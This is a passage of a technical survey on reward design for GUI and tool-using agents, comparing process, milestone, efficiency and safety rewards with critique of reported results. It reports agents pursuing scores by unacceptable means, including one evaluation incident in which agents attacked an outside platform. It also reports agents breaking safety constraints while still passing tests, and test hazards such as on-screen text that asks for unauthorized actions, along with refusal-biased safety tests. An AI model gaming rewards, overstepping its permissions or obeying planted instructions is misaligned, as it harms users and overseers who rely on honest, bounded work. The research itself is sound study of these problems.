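Suppose the shop sells two chairs with almost identical names, and the agent opens the wrong one. The click works and the page has a price field, so a grader that sees only the screens before and after will probably approve the step. The mistake may become visible several steps later, when the agent scrolls past the description. A grader that reads a fixed number of screens may still miss it, and each additional screen can distract it from the relevant evidence.

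Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, wait until the run is over and divide it according to what the agent was trying to do. A 27-billion-parameter model grades the run in five stages:

1. It reads the instruction and the agent's written responses, without the screenshots, and splits the run into consecutive groups of actions. Each group pursues one subgoal.
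2. For each group, it writes down the state that the task requires, the constraints to check and a sensible way to get there. Other valid routes still count.
3. It looks at the group's screenshots and gives each action two labels. One says whether the action was completed, partly completed, failed or uncertain. The other describes its contribution to the subgoal: milestone, useful and efficient, useful but inefficient, exploratory, redundant or harmful.
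4. It gives the whole group the same kinds of labels, this time for whether the agent reached the subgoal and whether the subgoal helped with the task.
5. It revises the group labels in light of all the other groups.

A fixed table converts each pair of labels to a score. A completed action scores 1.0 as a milestone and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0 for the other contributions, in the order listed. Partial or uncertain completion limits the score to 0.4, and failure gives 0. The same table converts the group labels. The process reward for an action then multiplies its own score by an adjusted group score:

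$$r_t^{\text{pr}} = r_t^{\text{act}}\big[\epsilon_g + (1-\epsilon_g)\, r^{\text{group}}\big], \qquad \epsilon_g = 0.1.$$

An action earns a high reward only if its own score is high and its group is useful. The constant $\epsilon_g$ preserves a tenth of the action's score even if the group is worthless.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tries to fill a spreadsheet column, fails, and succeeds on a second attempt. The grader puts the two attempts in separate groups, so the failed actions get no credit for the later success.

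The last step standardizes the process rewards over all steps of all runs of the task, and adds the result to GRPO's ordinary advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \hat A_i^{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t}^{\text{pr}} - \mu^{\text{pr}}}{\sigma^{\text{pr}}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

In the price-change example, two of eight runs succeeded, so the outcome advantage is +1.73 for a successful run and −0.58 for a failed one. If the process rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, plausible labels give the advantages in the table.

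| Action | Action score | Group score | Process reward | Advantage in a failed run | Advantage in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Catalogue" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.32 | +1.99 |
| Type 19.99 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 | −0.04 | +2.27 |
| Open "Settings" during a redundant search | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | −1.04 | +1.27 |
| Finish without saving | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.41 | – |

Typing the right price in a failed run now gets almost no penalty, while stopping too soon gets a large one. The detour is still rewarded in a successful run, because the outcome advantage outweighs the process advantage. If all eight runs fail, the process advantage still distinguishes better steps from worse ones.

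These scores combine correct execution with usefulness. The grader does not estimate the chance of success, but it reads the rest of the run, which provides evidence about which actions mattered.

### Results of training with grouped scores

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B separately on three OSWorld applications: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. For training, they chose 75 tasks that the untrained agent could solve within 32 attempts, so the 65 held-out tasks are much harder. Each figure in the table averages three evaluations of the trained agents.

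| Reward | All 140 tasks | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 22.6% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Outcome only | 30.4% | 51.4% | 6.2% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| Outcome and grouped step scores | 34.5% | 56.4% | 9.2% |

The grouped scores raised the success rate by 4.1 points over outcome-only training, which is about six tasks overall and two of the held-out ones. The method did better in all three applications. However, its overall success rate had a standard deviation of 5.7 points between evaluations of the same trained agents, and these figures do not include variation between training runs.

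A test on the 47 Impress tasks suggests that the way a grader divides a run can determine whether step scores help. Outcome-only training reached 41.6% success. With step scores, success was 43.3% when the grader used adaptive groups, 41.6% when it treated the whole run as one group, and 38.1% when it used fixed windows of five screenshots. The lead of the adaptive groups is less than one task.

### The cost of grading every step

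Scoring every step can take dozens of model judgments per run, while a script checks the outcome once. Each update in RLAnything uses 12 tasks, with eight runs per task, up to 30 steps per run and three verdicts per step. An update therefore needs up to 8,640 verdicts, compared with 96 outcome checks.

Grading whole runs in groups can use fewer tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes) than judging each step with a long context. On a set of runs from 177 applications across several platforms, the method of Shang and colleagues used about 124,000 tokens per run, while SeekJudge used 205,000 with the same underlying model. On another set, Shang's method used 70,000, compared with 26,000 for a simpler grader and 190,000 for another.

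Developers can avoid most of the delay by grading in the background. In the OSWorld experiments, the system collected 92.3 runs per hour without step scores, 60.3 when it waited for the grader after each run, and 87.9 when it started the next run immediately. Wan and colleagues start during the run, summarising each step while the software carries out the following actions. The grader still needs extra computing resources, a trade-off Wang and colleagues acknowledge in OpenClaw-RL.

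Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, avoid calling a judge model during training. Before training starts, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task with three kinds of items:

- Evidence items give credit for revealing relevant information.
- Execution items give credit for meeting a requirement of the task.
- Invalidity items penalize actions that the software cannot carry out.

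For the price change, an evidence item might be finding the product's page, and an execution item might be having 19.99 in the price field.

One part of the reward gives credit for an item whenever a step satisfies it. The other gives credit for evidence and execution items only the first time they are satisfied, so an agent gains less from repeating a completed step. Neither part depends on whether the run succeeds. When the researchers sampled runs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of them failed, but 72.2% of the actions in failed runs were still useful in some way, such as executing validly or making progress.

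With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than the methods it was compared with. WebShop, ALFWorld and the question-answering tasks all describe their states in text, which a program can compare with a checklist using little computation. An agent that works from screenshots would need access to the software's internal state, or a model to read the screen at every step, which would bring back much of the computation.

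## Paying for milestones on the way to the goal

A grader can reward the agent for each milestone a run reaches instead of judging every click. In the price-change example, the run that stopped without saving would get credit for three of the four milestones.

Agents often make partial progress on tasks they fail. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of its runs completed at least one milestone but failed the task.

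### Writing the list by hand or from recorded successes

People can write the milestones by hand. The WikiHow benchmark, a set of tasks in the how-to website's Android app, includes milestones that its software checks automatically. Few other interface benchmarks include such milestones, because each new task needs its own list.

*ProgRM* (2025) describes a way to extract milestones from recorded successes:

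1. The system collects successful runs of a task and groups the similar ones.
2. In each group, it finds the longest list of actions that the runs share in the same order. This list is called a recipe. A task with two distinct routes can have two recipes.
3. It matches any other run, including a failed one, to the recipe that the run completes most fully. An action that matches the third of five items in the recipe has a progress label of 3/5, and the actions after it keep that label until the next match.
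4. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict these labels from the earlier actions and the current screen. The reward for an action is the increase in predicted progress.

If the predictions are right, a wasted click earns nothing, and neither does a loop that reaches the same milestone again.

On 150 test tasks from WikiHow, an agent trained with this reward succeeded on 59.33%, one task more than an agent trained with an outcome reward (58.67%). When the progress labels came from WikiHow's own milestones, success rose by another four tasks, to 62.00%.

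The outcome reward in this comparison came from a trained model that misjudged 27% of runs, while the two progress models misjudged 9% and 6%. Some of the gain may therefore come from more accurate grading, and a script that checked the result would have been a stronger baseline. The model trained on extracted recipes sometimes gave a high score to a run in which the agent gave an article a thumbs-down instead of the required thumbs-up.

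### Milestones from the agent's own successes

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) build the list of milestones during training. Their method, ADMIRE, starts with eight attempts at a task. If any succeeds, the language model GPT-4o reads the instruction, action descriptions and screenshots from a successful run, and writes a short list of essential actions. It replaces names, dates and similar details with placeholders so that the list fits other versions of the task. In the shop, one milestone might be "Enter PRICE in the price field", where PRICE stands for any price.

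When a later run succeeds, GPT-4o compares it with the list. It is instructed to change the list only if the new run clearly shows a shorter or more precise set of steps.

The grader then checks each run against the list. It uses Sentence-BERT, a small language model, to convert the description of each action and the next unreached milestone into vectors, and measures their similarity $s_t$. If $s_t$ is above 0.75, the action counts as reaching the milestone, and a pointer moves to the next one. An action that matches a later milestone gets no reward until the pointer reaches that milestone.

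The milestone reward $M_t$ depends on whether the run succeeded. In a successful run, only the actions that reach a milestone earn it:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if action } t \text{ reaches a milestone} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a failed run, every action also earns a base reward for progress, where $k$ of the task's $K$ milestones have been reached:

$$M_t = \frac{k}{K} + \begin{cases} 0.5\, s_t & \text{if action } t \text{ reaches a milestone} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

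The total reward for the action is

$$R_t = O + 0.5\,F_t + 0.3 \times 0.99^{E} M_t.$$

$O$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. $F_t$ is −1 if the system cannot parse the action and 0 otherwise. $E$ is the number of training epochs so far. The weight on milestones halves about every 69 epochs, so the outcome gradually dominates the reward. GRPO then standardizes these rewards over all steps of all eight runs, which gives each action its own advantage.

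### Two runs of the price change

The table gives the rewards at the start of training for a successful run and for the run that stopped without saving, assuming that every matching description has a similarity of 0.9.

| Action | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Click "Catalogue" | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 Click "Products" (milestone) | 1.27 | 0.210 |
| 3–5 Search for the product | 1.00 each | 0.075 each |
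| 6 Open the product's page (milestone) | 1.27 | 0.285 |
| 7–9 Scroll to the price and select it | 1.00 each | 0.150 each |
| 10 Type 19.99 (milestone) | 1.27 | 0.360 |
| 11 Click "Save" (milestone) | 1.27 | – |
| 11 Finish without saving | – | 0.225 |
| 12 Read the confirmation and finish | 1.00 | – |

A failed run receives some reward for its progress. If all eight runs in a group fail, those that got further still score higher, so the group now provides a training signal.

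The reward is less good at identifying the mistake. Finishing without saving earns 0.225, three times as much as typing the product's name. These figures take $k$ to be the running count of milestones, as in the paper's algorithm. The paper's text defines $k$ as the total for the whole run, which would give both actions 0.225. Either way, the base reward measures how far the run got rather than which action ended it. The agent can still learn to save, because clicking "Save" on the same screen earns 1.27 when the run succeeds.

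Zheng and colleagues want to filter redundant actions out of successful runs. But a needed click on the search box and a pointless click on "Settings" both get 1.00. The method favours milestone actions over all others but does not distinguish useful clicks from wasted ones.

BEACON, Wang and colleagues' method for text environments, handles the failed run more precisely. It splits the run at each milestone and rewards only segments that end in one. Within a segment, the reward shrinks by 5% for each step before the milestone, so typing the product's name, two steps before it, gets 90% of the full reward. Finishing without saving gets no reward. BEACON also compares actions in a segment only with those of other runs that reached the same milestone, then adds GRPO's usual advantage for the whole run.

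### Milestones against outcome and step rewards

Zheng and colleagues trained two agents on AndroidWorld with three rewards. For the process reward, GPT-4o judged whether each action helped, using the screens before and after it. The agents did not train on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small web tasks adapted for phones, so their results there measure how well the training transfers.

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
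|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Milestones beat the next-best reward in every column, but only by two to five tasks. On AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter agent completed 51 of 116 tasks with milestones and 46 with the outcome reward. Zheng and colleagues mark their results as statistically significant, but if each task counts as one independent trial, the standard error of this 4.3-point difference is about 6.5 points. Comparing the agents on the same tasks reduces the error somewhat, but the lead is still weak evidence on its own.

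Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop and ALFWorld with GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which all compare runs in groups. Milestones again led to the highest success rate in all six combinations of benchmark and algorithm. With DAPO on ALFWorld, for example, success was 78.9% with the outcome reward, 85.1% with the process reward and 87.5% with milestones.

Checking milestones also adds little training time. An average training epoch on AndroidWorld took 167 seconds with the outcome reward, 188 with milestones and 388 with GPT-4o judging every step.

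### Do milestones help most on hard tasks?

The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 14.3% of AndroidWorld's hard tasks before training, 9.5% after training with outcome rewards, 14.3% with process rewards and 19.0% with milestone rewards. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward can damage what a model already knows, and that milestones are uniquely effective on long tasks.

Their appendix says that annotators rated difficulty mainly by the length and scope of the work, but it does not give the number of tasks at each level. The percentages for hard tasks fit 3, 2, 3 and 4 successes out of 21. Those for easy and medium tasks fit totals of 63 and 32, which together with the 21 hard tasks make AndroidWorld's 116. Yet *AppVLM* (2025) lists 61 easy, 36 medium and 19 hard tasks for the same benchmark. The success counts for the outcome reward are also inconsistent, since the three levels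 sum to 42 tasks while the overall rate of 39.7% implies 46.

Even if the counts are right, they are too small to support either conclusion. An agent that solves one hard task in seven would solve three of 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so three equally good agents could easily score two, three and four.

BEACON provides better evidence that milestones matter more on long tasks, though only in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 20 points over GRPO on tasks of up to four steps, 13 points on tasks of five to seven steps, and 39 points on longer tasks, where success rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. Better credit assignment explains part of the gain on the longer tasks, since GiGPO, which doesn't use milestones, reached 79.5% on them.

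BEACON scored 91.4% overall on ALFWorld, 1.3 points below ECPO, and 75.6% on WebShop, 3.7 points above it. ECPO learns from the success signal alone. With 7 billion parameters, BEACON led by 2.6 points on ALFWorld and 5.0 on WebShop. The two methods' figures come from separate experiments, and BEACON uses extra information. In WebShop, for instance, its milestones are page changes that bring the agent closer to the target product, so grading them requires knowing which product that is.

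### Which parts of ADMIRE matter?

Zheng and colleagues compared their changing list with lists that stayed fixed during training.

| Milestones | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, written by people | 28.4% | 55.6% | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| Fixed, from the trained 7B agent | 27.6% | 54.4% | – | – |
| Updated during training | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

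With updating, the agent completed three more AndroidWorld tasks than with the human-written lists at both sizes. The paper reports that updating did better in all settings, but the human list scored higher in the last column. Most of the benefit over an outcome reward may therefore come from having milestones at all, and the main advantage of automatic milestones may be that nobody has to write them.

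Removing the base reward from failed runs hurt performance most. The agent apparently needs credit for overall progress as well as for the few actions that reach a milestone. Adding the same base reward to successful runs also made results worse.

Removing the decay did no harm and raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score on MobileMiniWob++ to 62.0%. Zheng and colleagues infer that updated milestones stay useful throughout training. The standardization could also explain this result. If all runs in a group fail or all succeed, the outcome reward is the same at every step, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on milestones. Apart from penalties for invalid actions, the decay therefore affects only groups with mixed results.

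The initial weight mattered more. On AndroidWorld, success was 39.7% with a weight of 0, peaked at 44.0% with 0.3, and declined when the weight reached 0.9. Since 0.3 scored best on the test itself, the headline result may slightly overstate the method's performance.

### Valid routes that go unpaid

Suppose the shop's home page has a search box, and the agent uses it to find the product without opening the catalogue. The pointer then stays at "Open the catalogue", and no later milestone counts. If the agent edits the price but forgets to save, it gets no more reward than if it had stayed on the home page. If it saves, it still gets the outcome reward of 1 at every step and loses only the bonuses. The rigid order therefore matters most in failed runs, where the agent depends on partial credit.

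Revising the list can help once the new route has succeeded. In a note-deletion task, agents trained with a fixed list usually reached the first two milestones but rarely the later ones, while agents trained with an updated list kept reaching all four. But ADMIRE keeps one list per task, so when two routes are equally good, it can still give no milestone rewards for one of them. *ProgRM* reduces this problem by keeping several recipes, though it too needs a recorded success for each route. Shang and colleagues' adaptive groups need no fixed list.

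### Checking the description or the result

ADMIRE checks an action's description, so it can reward things that did not happen. If the agent describes its action as clicking "Save" but clicks beside the button, the description still matches. Because the milestones use placeholders, "Enter PRICE in the price field" also matches 1999 as well as 19.99, and a milestone for opening PRODUCT matches the wrong chair as well as the right one. The outcome check rules out such errors in successful runs, but in failed runs they can earn the same partial credit as correct work.

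The matching is also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues had people label 500 pairs of milestones and action descriptions, about half of them matches. Sentence-BERT classified 81.3% correctly at its best threshold, and GPT-4o 85.39%. The researchers use Sentence-BERT because it took 11 seconds, compared with 780 for GPT-4o. These tests measure whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they do not count cases where an action failed but its description sounds accurate.

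Other systems use the software's state. BEACON reads milestones from state changes that its text environments report. *OS-Themis* (2026) describes graders that divide a run into milestones and verify each one from nearby changes on the screen. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the things the task is about. For the price change, these might be the product, its price and the shop's confirmation that the new price was saved.

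At each screen, a vision-language model reports whether each of these entities is visible, how confident it is, and what state the entity is in, such as selected, edited or committed. Each entity has a score $s_{t,i}$, which equals the model's confidence while the entity is visible. When it disappears, the score decays by a factor of 0.8 per step for lasting context such as an app, and 0.5 for everything else. A high score or any change in score marks the step as a candidate milestone. The model then checks the candidate against other screenshots from the run in which the same entities appeared. The reward is

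$$\hat r_t = 0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,k_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the weighted average of the entities' scores and $k_t$ is 1 if the model confirms that the step achieved something new. With all entities visible at a confidence of 0.9, a step earns 0.36, or 0.96 if it is a confirmed milestone. The model's instructions tell it to reject unsaved edits, so typing 19.99 should not count as a confirmed milestone, but saving it should.

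Hao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on AndroidWorld with several rewards, using graders of two sizes.

| Reward | Success with a 9B grader | Success with a 27B grader |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE, simplified | 56.90% | 57.76% |
| OS-Themis | 58.62% | 60.34% |
| StainFlow | 60.34% | 62.28% |

The agent succeeded on 48.28% of tasks before training and on 54.31% with the outcome reward alone. ADMIRE's lead over the outcome reward was three or four tasks. Hao and colleagues' version of ADMIRE gave a reward of 1 for actions that reached a milestone and 0 for all others. It left out the base reward that mattered most in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, so the full method might have done better. The two systems that check screens had higher success rates, but StainFlow beat *OS-Themis* by only about two tasks with each grader.

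Hao and colleagues also argue that StainFlow's rewards are better because they separate successful from failed runs more clearly. With the larger grader, steps in successful runs earned 0.81 on average and those in failed runs 0.39, compared with 0.37 and 0.15 for ADMIRE. But training standardizes the step rewards within each group, so multiplying them all by a constant makes no difference. ADMIRE's averages are low mainly because most steps do not reach a milestone.

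### Tasks that no run has solved

ADMIRE cannot give partial credit for a task until the agent has solved it once. By epoch 100, 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end of training 92.7% did. The remaining tasks never got milestones, although a success signal is least useful for them.

The coverage is surprisingly high for an agent that solves only 44.0% of the test tasks. One success in many attempts is enough to create a list, which then helps score every later failure. Human reviewers rated 87.7% of the final lists as good or perfect, and fewer than 5% referred to parts of the interface that did not exist.

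For the remaining tasks, people can write the milestones, or another model can supply successful runs, as GPT-4o-mini did for some of *ProgRM*'s data. StainFlow gets its first entities from the instruction, so it can reward progress before any run succeeds.

### What human-labelled subgoals show

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of partial progress on desktop tasks. It has 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them, keeping only tasks in which earlier subgoals are necessary for later ones. Annotators spent over 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels on the steps of recorded runs. For each step, they noted which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

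The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that best matched these labels, to grade new runs. The table shows six of the 14 agents they tested and counts only feasible subgoals.

| Agent | Subgoals completed | Tasks with every subgoal completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, 125B | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M3, 428B | 52.5% | 28.9% |
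| Qwen 3.5, 122B | 42.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27B | 29.0% | 10.2% |

The weakest agent finished one task in ten but completed almost three subgoals in ten. A single success reward would give no credit for most of that progress, so milestones could provide much more training signal for such an agent. The risk is that an agent can earn more milestone reward without being better at finishing tasks. In the top two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Claude Opus 4.8 but finished fewer whole tasks.

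The labels also suggest that models can check milestones more reliably than the steps between them. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the human labels, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, but only 74.7 on whether a step made progress. A second human scored 97.6 and 94.1. This favours milestones over step scores as a reward, although Wang, Zhang and their colleagues leave training on these subgoals to future work.

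Grading a run cost about $0.82 with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $0.05 with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, and Luna judged 91.2% correctly.

Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that does not exist. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5. Agents also wasted steps on tasks they eventually finished. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps that had nothing to do with the goal. A reward based only on reaching milestones would not have penalized those steps.

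## Scoring a whole run on success, efficiency and safety

The designs described so far mostly aim to help the agent finish more tasks. But users also care how long the agent takes and what else it changes along the way. This is a second reason to split the reward, and it would apply even if agents learned well from a single success signal.

### What a check of the final state misses

Suppose the agent sets the wrong chair's price to 19.99 and saves it, then notices the mistake, restores the old price and edits the right chair. The final prices are what the user wanted, but for a few minutes customers could have bought the first chair too cheaply. A script that reads the prices afterwards cannot detect this, or whether the agent did something forbidden along the way, such as logging in with a colleague's password.

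A script can detect damage that remains at the end of a run, but only if its author included a check for it. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, took 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete and built 45 versions with an added hazard, such as a decoy file or a protected setting. The instructions stayed the same, and every version still had a safe solution. The agent passed the original success test on all 45, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it also broke a safety constraint, for example by overwriting unrelated content. A one-bit reward based on the original test would have given those 17 runs full reward. The hazards were designed to tempt the agent, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

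In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside platform during an evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite the incident in *OSWorld-Pro* as evidence that capable agents may pursue a good score by unacceptable means, which checking only the final result would not reveal.

### Rewarding shorter successes

*MobileGUI-RL*, whose concern about agents that give up early came up above, describes a reward that depends on both success and the number of steps $n$:

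$$R = \begin{cases} \operatorname{clip}(e^{-\lambda n},\, \alpha_{\min},\, \alpha_{\max}) & \text{if the run succeeds} \\ -\beta\,(1 - n/T) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

The first line multiplies the usual reward of 1 by an efficiency factor that shrinks with every step. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast the factor shrinks, and the clip function keeps it between two limits. The second line penalizes a failed run more the earlier it stops, up to a maximum of $\beta$. $T$ is the step limit, which was 25 in the experiments. A vision-language model decides from the last few screenshots whether the run succeeded.

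The table applies this reward to the price change, with $\lambda = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.5$ and no clipping, for illustration.

| Run | One-bit reward | Reward with efficiency and early exits |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 12 actions | 1 | 0.79 |
| Succeeds in 24 actions | 1 | 0.62 |
| Fails at the 25-step limit | 0 | 0 |
| Stops after 11 actions without saving | 0 | −0.28 |
| Gives up after 3 actions | 0 | −0.44 |

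The order makes sense for successful runs but less so for failed ones, because an agent that wanders around the site until it reaches the limit scores higher than one that does everything except save.

The researchers compared this reward with a one-bit reward on AndroidWorld.

| Reward | 7B agent | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Success only | 23.5% | 35.5% |
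| Success, efficiency and early exits | 30.0% | 44.8% |

The richer reward added 6.5 and 9.3 points, or about eight and eleven tasks. GRPO still gives every step in a run the same advantage, so these gains do not come from crediting individual steps more precisely.

The paper's explanation is that the reward still distinguishes between runs when every run in a group succeeds, so these groups now contribute to training. The system discards groups in which every run fails, so the early-exit penalty can only matter in groups with mixed results. A preference for short runs may also help the agent succeed, since Ding and colleagues found that redundant actions in an agent's history can lower its success rate.

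The comparison does not test the efficiency factor and the early-exit penalty separately. It also reports only success rates, which do not show whether the agents became faster. The order of the training tasks mattered about as much as the reward. Success fell to 25.0% and 34.0% when the researchers kept the full reward but presented the tasks in random order instead of from easy to hard.

### Requiring completion without harm

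Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define a reward that an agent can earn only by finishing the task safely:

$$r = r_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[(s_t, a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}\big].$$

Here $r_c$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the task the agent completed, and $T$ is the number of steps in the run. $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of forbidden events. Each factor in the product is 1 if the step avoids them and 0 otherwise, so one forbidden event reduces the reward for the whole run to 0. Refusing a task that has a safe solution also gives a reward of 0.

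A program checks for forbidden events after every action, because the agent might cause harm and then restore the original state, as in the example of the two chairs. The researchers create hazards by adding one of five things to an ordinary task: a deceptive pop-up, on-screen text that asks for an unauthorized action, a fake copy of a website, login details unrelated to the task, or a note containing malicious instructions.

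Their method, SCOPE, uses the two conditions to choose recorded runs for a 9-billion-parameter model to copy, and does not use this product as a reward in reinforcement learning. From 914 tasks with hazards, the researchers kept 460 runs that finished the task safely. They added 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 81 examples in which the agent refuses because the goal is harmful or no safe solution exists. The model then trained with GRPO on ordinary tasks, with a reward for completion alone.

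The researchers tested the model's ability on OSWorld and its safety on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which an innocent-looking instruction can lead to harm. They gave the versions that copied different mixtures of runs the same number of training steps.

| Training | Success on OSWorld | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and hazard runs | 53.2% | 13.0% |
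| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary runs and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Almost all of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals. But OS-BLIND counts a run as safe whenever the harm does not occur, whether the agent found a safe route, refused or failed. The test therefore favours refusal and may undervalue the hazard runs, which teach the agent to continue safely.

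Reinforcement learning for task completion raised success on OSWorld by 4.5 points and lowered harm avoidance by 2 points, or six tasks. Training on success alone did little damage to the caution the model had already learned, at least in runs of up to 100 updates. The experiment does not show whether using the product as the reward would have taught that caution.

### Separating effort from result

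An agent can fail a task without making any mistakes. If the shop's login session has expired and the user hasn't given the agent a password, the agent can't change the price. An outcome reward then gives an agent that clearly reports the problem the same score as one that fails through carelessness.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a grader that gives each run two scores. A language model first turns the instruction into a list of criteria, without seeing the run, so that it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did. The process score is the share of available points the agent earns on these criteria. Criteria whose conditions do not arise, such as what to do if a product is sold out, do not count. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

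| What happens in the shop | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the right price and nothing else | Full | Success |
| A login page blocks the agent, which reports this clearly | Full | Failure |
| The agent changes the wrong product's price | Reduced | Failure |
| The agent changes the right price but also adds an unrequested discount | Reduced | Failure |

The process score here rates the execution of the whole run rather than rewarding individual actions. A separate pass checks for side effects, which a list written before the run cannot cover completely.

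The process and outcome scores often differ. Rosset and colleagues graded two agents on three sets of web tasks, counting a process score of at least 0.8 as a success. The process success rate was 8 to 24 percentage points higher than the outcome success rate. Blocked tasks explain only part of this gap, because an agent can also earn 80% of the process points and get the final answer wrong.

In training, the distinction between process scores and outcome rewards matters most when an obstacle affects only some runs. An outcome reward gives no signal if the same login page stops all eight runs in a group. But if an anti-bot check stops three of them at random, GRPO penalizes those three for bad luck. A process score could avoid that penalty, though Rosset and colleagues tested the grader only against human judgements and did not train an agent with it.

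They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and in-house experts, 140 runs | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Grader and outside annotators, 106 runs | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| One outside annotator and another | 0.53–0.57 | 0.36–0.45 |

The grader rarely accepted a failed run, passing 1% of the runs judged to be failures by the experts and 8% of those judged to be failures by the outside annotators. Its strictness also led it to reject almost a third of the runs that people considered successful.

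Rosset and colleagues conclude that the grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But for outcomes, the outside annotators had already seen the grader's verdict and reasoning when they gave the labels that produced the kappa of 0.58. Their earlier, independent judgements agreed with the grader's at a kappa of only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure after the grader had pointed out a problem. This was not only deference, since one annotator described real errors that he or she had overlooked. Still, 0.58 probably overstates the independent agreement.

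People also agreed less about process than about outcomes, so a process reward will be noisier than an outcome reward, even if the grader is as good as a person.

### Which parts of a safety reward matter?

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, split a reward for safe behaviour into four components. Their agents call tools, such as web search, through text commands instead of operating a screen, so the results may not carry over fully to interface agents. The components are:

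- tool-use safety, which covers unauthorized tools and unsafe sequences of calls;
- argument safety, which covers incorrect or malicious inputs to those tools;
- response safety, which covers the final answer, including answers based on bad tool outputs;
- helpfulness, which covers whether the agent achieved the user's legitimate goal.

For each training task, a language model writes yes-or-no criteria under the relevant headings. Programs check all the criteria except those about refusals, which a model judges. The reward is a weighted average of the component scores, with further penalties for unfinished runs and missing reasoning.

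The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,353 tasks, then repeated the training four times, leaving out one component each time. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average risk score on four safety tests.

| Component left out | Safety | Accuracy in calling tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5% |
| Response safety | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
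| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7% |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4% |

Response safety and tool-use safety clearly contribute to the result. The effect of argument safety is less obvious. Training without it raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8, so a developer who looked only at safety would have dropped it. An agent that uses tools less competently may also do less harm with them, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean better judgement.

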